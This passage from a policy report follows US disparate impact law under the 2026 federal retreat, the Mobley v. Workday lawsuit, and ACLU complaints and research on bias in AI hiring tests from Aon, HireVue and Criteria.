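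The main example was New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others and the city feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

The office concluded that disparate impact claims are constitutional, but only as a way of exposing practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. On this reading, an employer only has to show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and background checks and aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related. Applicants have to prove that the particular practice caused the gap and identify an alternative that is equally effective, taking cost into account. The employer wins if it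 is reasonably debatable whether the alternative is equally effective.

The office did not discuss AI, but its limits would block much of what the hiring memo's signatories wanted. An employer could probably defend a model that scores CVs as a rational way to sort thousands of applications, without showing that it picks better workers. A model with less racial disparity would not count as an alternative if it were even slightly less accurate. The signatories of the July 2021 comment had proposed that such a model should count for lenders.

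The office also wrote that a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. A developer who compares ten models and chooses the one with the smallest racial gap could violate that principle. Yet the office treats an employer's refusal to adopt an equally good, less harmful alternative as a sign of discrimination. It did not explain how an employer can look for such alternatives without considering their racial effects.

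The office and the memo's signatories both disliked the 1978 guidelines, but for opposite reasons. The signatories worried that validation could be too easy. The office called the documentation burden unlawful, counting between 19 and 34 "essential" requirements for a validation study, depending on the type.

Burrows, who chaired the EEOC until 2025, replied to the opinion in September. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argued that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows also argued that disparate impact law favours no group, because it forbids only unjustified disparities and protects workers of every race.

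Burrows gave the example of a test that had kept women from truck-driving jobs. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. The EEOC used disparate impact law to win them relief in 2021. Burrows argued that the same law gives employers a reason to check that AI tools work as advertised.

Burrows also rejected the office's use of *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision on voting rights. The Court limited liability to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and the office wanted to read Title VII the same way. She argued that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race to draw an electoral district, while the employment provisions are race-neutral.

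The two sides agree that job-relatedness is a defence but disagree about how much proof an employer should need. Burrows has the stronger argument in a case like the truck drivers', where the employer had no evidence. Her reply is less convincing when a useful test is expensive to validate, because the employer may well find it safer to adjust the results.

The office has more trouble with precedent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate impact, the Supreme Court ruled against the employer even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The office answered that the risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power had still been serious, and the company had rigidly segregated its jobs. But the Court had written that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices,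 "not simply the motivation".

Courts do not have to follow the opinion, and private applicants can still sue. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warned employers not to treat the opinion as permission to stop monitoring their selection tools.

### The agencies in late 2026

Lucas welcomed the opinion and said it would "provide clarity" about constitutional limits, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). Her agency has since been dismantling the tools that the hiring memo's signatories wanted to strengthen. On 21 July it voted to scrap the EEO-1 report, in which larger employers give the race and sex of their workers. The signatories had wanted the report to cover disability too. *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026) urged readers to defend the report before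 public comments closed on 24 August.

In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). State and local laws on hiring people with criminal records still apply (SHRM, 2026, *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Hiring Guidance*).

The EEOC may rescind the 1978 guidelines next. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent the White House a proposal to rescind "decades-old guidelines" that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination, a description that fits the 1978 guidelines. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the guidelines from its regulations.

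HUD's proposal to delete its disparate impact regulation was still pending in August 2026. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special purpose credit programs, which the finance memo's signatories had wanted it to encourage. It has since changed the regulation, and a lawsuit over the change is under way. The FTC gave up disparate impact cases in August 2026, arguing that they exceed its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

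### The Workday lawsuit

Now that the agencies are no longer involved, the main test of AI hiring software is a private lawsuit. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that he alleges the company's algorithm discriminated against him based on his race, age and disability.

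Workday argued that the discrimination laws did not cover it because it supplies software to employers and does not hire the applicants itself. SafeRent had made a similar argument in housing. In April 2024, early in the case, the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley on this point. Three months later, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California let him proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent.

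On 16 May 2025, three weeks after Trump's order on disparate impact, Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on the age claim. This allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40, who could choose to join. In her order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin reasoned that Mobley had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's AI recommendations to score, sort, rank or screen people, and that the court could decide for all the older applicants together whether that policy has a disparate impact on them.

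Workday speculated that the group might include "hundreds of millions" of people. According to People of Color in Tech (2026), Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to deny them notice. Workday called the case meritless and said the ruling "relies on allegations, not evidence". Workday is right about the ruling, because Lin had not decided whether the software discriminates.

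In January 2026 Workday tried to end the age claim by arguing that the federal law on age discrimination does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin rejected the argument and followed a 2017 decision of her own court, HR Dive reports. She later refused to let Workday appeal immediately to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, according to the case log in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If the Ninth Circuit later agrees with Workday, the federal age claim will fail regardless of how the software performed.

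The June 2026 opinion does not directly affect that claim. Age discrimination comes under a separate statute, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left it aside because the Constitution treats age differently from race. Plaintiffs can also sue under state law. On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California's employment law to continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from California, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted more cases from state agencies and private plaintiffs as federal agencies' cases dwindled.

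Mobley's lawyers can demand evidence from Workday through the court, which gives them some of the access that the hiring memo's signatories wanted the EEOC to seek. But this took years of litigation, and Workday can still ask Lin to break up the collective once both sides have examined the evidence. The collective also covers only age claims, so winning would not establish that the software is biased against Black applicants. In a race case under Title VII, an employer or software company can now cite the June opinion, and the EEOC is unlikely to file a brief for the plaintiff.

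## How did the ACLU carry the argument forward?

On 25 January 2024 the ACLU and five other organisations wrote to Charlotte Burrows at the EEOC to follow up on the hiring memo of July 2021. Their letter, *EEOC priorities on automated systems and technological discrimination* (2024), is the clearest documented link between the 2021 papers and the ACLU's later work. The other links are mostly cases of the same people making similar points again.

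The signatories praised the EEOC's AI initiative, its guidance and the iTutorGroup case, then repeated much of the 2021 list. They still wanted technical studies, investigations that did not depend on a complaint, and disability data in the EEO-1 report. They also wanted a broader definition of a job applicant. Under a Labor Department rule, federal contractors had to count people as applicants only if they had expressed interest in a job. If an algorithm never showed someone the advertisement, that person did not appear in the contractor's records.

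Other requests went further than those made in 2021. The EEOC's guidance of 2022 and 2023 was informal, and the signatories wanted the full commission to vote on guidance or rules, which courts would be more likely to follow. They wanted the agency to say that employers must tell applicants in advance what a test measures and how, because disabled applicants who don't know this can't tell whether to ask for an accommodation. They also raised concerns about software that monitors employees, which may flag a break as idleness when a pregnant or disabled worker has a legal right to it.

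The signatories also asked when a software company is itself liable for discrimination. Six days earlier, a judge had dismissed the first version of Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday but let him try again with more facts about the company's role in hiring. The EEOC gave its view that April in a brief supporting Mobley. By the end of January 2025, the agency had withdrawn the guidance that the signatories wanted it to expand.

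### Essays, testimony and public services

ReNika Moore, who directs the ACLU's Racial Justice Program, published an essay in the Washington Post less than four weeks after Akselrod's, and the ACLU reposted it that November. In *We Must Get Racism Out of Automated Decision-Making*, Moore (2021) compared AI with the interstate highways, which brought economic growth but displaced more than a million Americans, most of them Black and low-income. Akselrod had begun with the same worry about who is harmed by growth. Moore also repeated the coalition's complaint that the federal AI task force had no civil rights specialist, though she cited neither the coalition's letter nor Akselrod.

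Moore noted that people could see the highway bulldozers and organise against them, whereas algorithmic bias is hard to see. She gave the example of Facebook, which the ACLU sued in 2018 over algorithms that kept women from seeing advertisements for jobs such as truck driver. Facebook announced reforms, but in 2021 researchers at the University of Southern California found that it was still showing different job advertisements to women and men.

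Akselrod helped prepare Moore's testimony to the EEOC on 31 January 2023, *Navigating Employment Discrimination in AI and Automated Systems* (Moore, 2023). Moore told the story of Willie Boyd, one of the Black workers who sued Duke Power. After Title VII passed, the company dropped its openly racist rules but began requiring two general knowledge tests for jobs outside its lowest-paid department, which blocked Black workers from transferring. Moore argued that a new selection method can look fairer than the old one and have the same effect.

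Moore also cited a comparison with human decisions, which Akselrod's essay had lacked. In a 2022 study by Learning Collider, a research group, a standard AI hiring tool selected 50 percent fewer Black applicants than people did. This supports Akselrod's claim that AI "has worsened" discrimination, at least for that type of tool. But she acknowledged that few researchers had run controlled comparisons, so one study can't show what most hiring software does.

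By August 2023 Akselrod was writing specifically about hiring, with Cody Venzke, an ACLU policy lawyer. *How Artificial Intelligence Might Prevent You From Getting Hired* (Akselrod and Venzke, 2023) described a CV screening tool that had linked success at work to being named Jared and playing lacrosse in high school. The hiring memo's signatories had worried about such irrelevant correlations. Akselrod and Venzke told employers to stop using high-risk tools and discussed bills in Congress and the states, while still asking the EEOC for standards and enforcement. They also listed public benefits among the areas where AI was in use, which Akselrod had not done in 2021.

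In a separate study of government software, *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), ACLU data scientist Marissa Gerchick and colleagues examined a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses when someone reports possible child neglect. The tool uses county records to score the family, and staff consider the score when deciding whether to investigate. The developers had no direct record of which children were in danger, so the model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. As with eviction filings, a model that predicts removals can reproduce the habits of the people who decide on them. Families who rely on public services also have more records for the tool to count against them.

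### The complaints

While it was still asking agencies to set policy, the ACLU began filing complaints against companies that sell hiring tests. The companies that have replied dispute the allegations.

Aon says it gives more than 30 million assessments a year to employers' applicants and staff worldwide. Law360 reported that the ACLU filed a class-wide action with the EEOC over Aon's tests in late 2023, on behalf of a biracial, autistic job applicant. On 30 May 2024, the ACLU filed a broader complaint with the FTC, titled *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief*.

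The ACLU's main target was ADEPT-15, a personality test that asks applicants how strongly they agree with pairs of statements and uses their answers to choose the next pair. Legal Dive reported that one statement is about having difficulty telling how people feel from their faces. Autistic applicants are more likely to agree with it, which could lower their score even for a job where reading faces doesn't matter. A second product, vidAssess-AI, transcribes recorded interviews and scores the words against the same personality traits. The ACLU argued that it adds speech recognition errors to the personality test's faults.

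The most concrete evidence concerns the third product, a memory game called gridChallenge. In Aon's own study, white test-takers had the highest average score and Black test-takers the lowest. These averages don't show how many people employers rejected, because that depends on the cut-off score. The evidence on ADEPT-15 is less direct, since the ACLU relied on the overlap between the test's traits and the signs of autism and mental illness. In its marketing, Aon described a case in which candidates who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to others. But that comparison leaves out anyone who kept a disability private, and a figure for all disabilities together could hide a problem for autistic people.

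The ACLU used section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Aon had advertised its tests as "bias-free" and told candidates there was "no possibility of bias". This let the ACLU challenge the seller directly, without having to show that Aon counts as an employment agency. Aon replied that its tests follow EEOC and professional guidelines and that clients use them alongside other checks.

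The complaint was still pending in March 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*. The FTC has since given up disparate impact cases, which makes it less likely to act on the claim that the tests are unfair. It could still decide that Aon's advertising was false.

**Intuit and HireVue.** On 19 March 2025 the ACLU and its partners filed a complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman. She had worked for the software company Intuit for five tax seasons, the last three as a lead supporting about 400 tax associates. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination*, her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion in 2024, and Intuit required a recorded video interview on HireVue's platform.

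D.K. asked for a human captioner. Intuit told her the platform had subtitles, but she found no way to turn them on and had to use her browser's less accurate automatic captions. Intuit rejected her and later sent feedback advising her to "practice active listening".

The ACLU alleged that HireVue's software can transcribe an applicant's speech, interpret the transcript with a language model and score the result, so an early error carries through to the score. It cited a study in which several speech recognition systems got, on average, about half the words wrong for deaf and hard of hearing speakers. D.K. had reportedly met this problem before, when Intuit's software misheard her and marked her down for straying from a customer service script. Intuit responded by taking her off phone calls.

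The complaint invokes Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and Title VII. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

If Friedman is right, the claim that AI misjudged D.K.'s speech in the interview fails. D.K. inferred that software had written the feedback because of the sender's address and the generic wording, which are weak evidence. The captioning claim would survive, because an employer can fail to accommodate a deaf applicant without using AI. The two agencies must first investigate whether there is cause to believe discrimination occurred, and neither has announced a finding.

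On 6 October 2026 the ACLU and its Northern California affiliate asked the California Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation. The complaint focuses on Emotify, which asks applicants to match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU (2026) alleged that this task closely resembles clinical tests for autism and so may screen out qualified autistic people.

The legal argument is simpler than in the earlier complaints. Before making a job offer, an employer may ask whether applicants can do the work, but the ADA and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act forbid it to ask about disabilities or require a medical examination. If Emotify is a medical examination, using it before an offer is unlawful whether or not autistic applicants score lower. Akselrod called using such a test early in hiring "patently unlawful", but elsewhere the announcement says only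 that the test "could violate" the two laws. The outcome will probably depend on whether a test that resembles a diagnostic tool counts as a medical examination if nobody uses it for diagnosis. Criteria has not published a reply, and the department has not announced a decision.

### From Washington to the states, and from race to disability

The ACLU filed its Aon complaints only with federal agencies. Two months after President Trump returned to office, it filed the Intuit complaint with both Colorado and the EEOC. It filed the Criteria complaint only with California. This shift toward the states is consistent with the federal retreat from disparate impact, although the ACLU's announcement of the Criteria complaint did not give that as a reason.

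The ACLU has mostly relied on established civil rights laws in these state cases. Colorado passed a law on AI discrimination in 2024, but legislators delayed and then replaced it before it took effect, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*.

Some of the officials the ACLU once lobbied now work on the same side as Akselrod. Bains (2026) thanked Akselrod, Burrows, Alondra Nelson and Jenny Yang for their comments on *When Machines Discriminate*, a paper on disparate impact and AI. The last three were in government in 2021 when they received the letter or the hiring memo.

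The argument has also narrowed since Akselrod's essay. All three complaints are about hiring tests, and although each also alleges racial bias, the most detailed allegations concern disability. The federal retreat can't have started this shift, because the ACLU filed its first charges against Aon in 2023. One likely reason is that software companies had neglected disability. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which also signed the January 2024 letter, told Law360 that they tend to "completely ignore" the effects of their products on disabled people. Disability law also allows claims that don't depend on statistics about thousands of applicants, such as a claim that an applicant was refused a captioner.

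The ACLU has continued to address the other subjects. It commented on tenant screening when the FTC and CFPB asked for evidence, and its page on the Racial Justice Program's work, *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, still lists employment, housing and credit.

### Documenting the tools

Friedman's reply to the Intuit complaint shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish which software an employer used. In *The Critical Role of Research in the Fight for Algorithmic Accountability*, Gerchick and Akselrod (2024) argued that independent researchers can help by testing the products employers buy. Studies showing that speech recognition works less well for Black speakers and people with speech disabilities supported the case against vidAssess-AI, but they did not test vidAssess-AI itself.

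Gerchick and Akselrod suggested testing these products with matched applications, as researchers already did with human recruiters. The results could show regulators and private lawyers where to look for discrimination. They could also persuade employers to stop buying a tool, without anyone having to win a lawsuit.

To help researchers, the two adapted the "model card", a short standard document describing an AI system. Their version records how a hiring tool works, when employers use it, how to interpret its scores, and whether anyone has checked its validity and effects on different groups. The ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024) applies the format to Aon's products, and many of the answers are "unknown". The ACLU could not establish which employers used the tools or whether those employers had validated them. It also noted that Aon's technical documentation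 for ADEPT-15, which it had used for the FTC complaint, no longer seemed publicly available.

The cards would be more useful if the companies had to complete them and someone independent checked the answers. The ACLU wrote these cards while pursuing Aon, and they mix description with accusations, such as "the discrimination inherent in ADEPT-15".

New York City already requires employers to publish audits of some hiring tools, but Gerchick and Akselrod reported in a separate article that they had found only about a dozen. The law doesn't require audits to cover disability or age. Some of the audits they found did not name the tool, and many pooled data from several employers, which can hide discrimination. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and each has 100 Black and 100 white applicants. One advances 20 Black and 40 white applicants, and the other advances 40 Black and 20 white applicants.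 The pooled audit would show 60 from each group and no gap, even though each employer advanced one group at twice the rate of the other.
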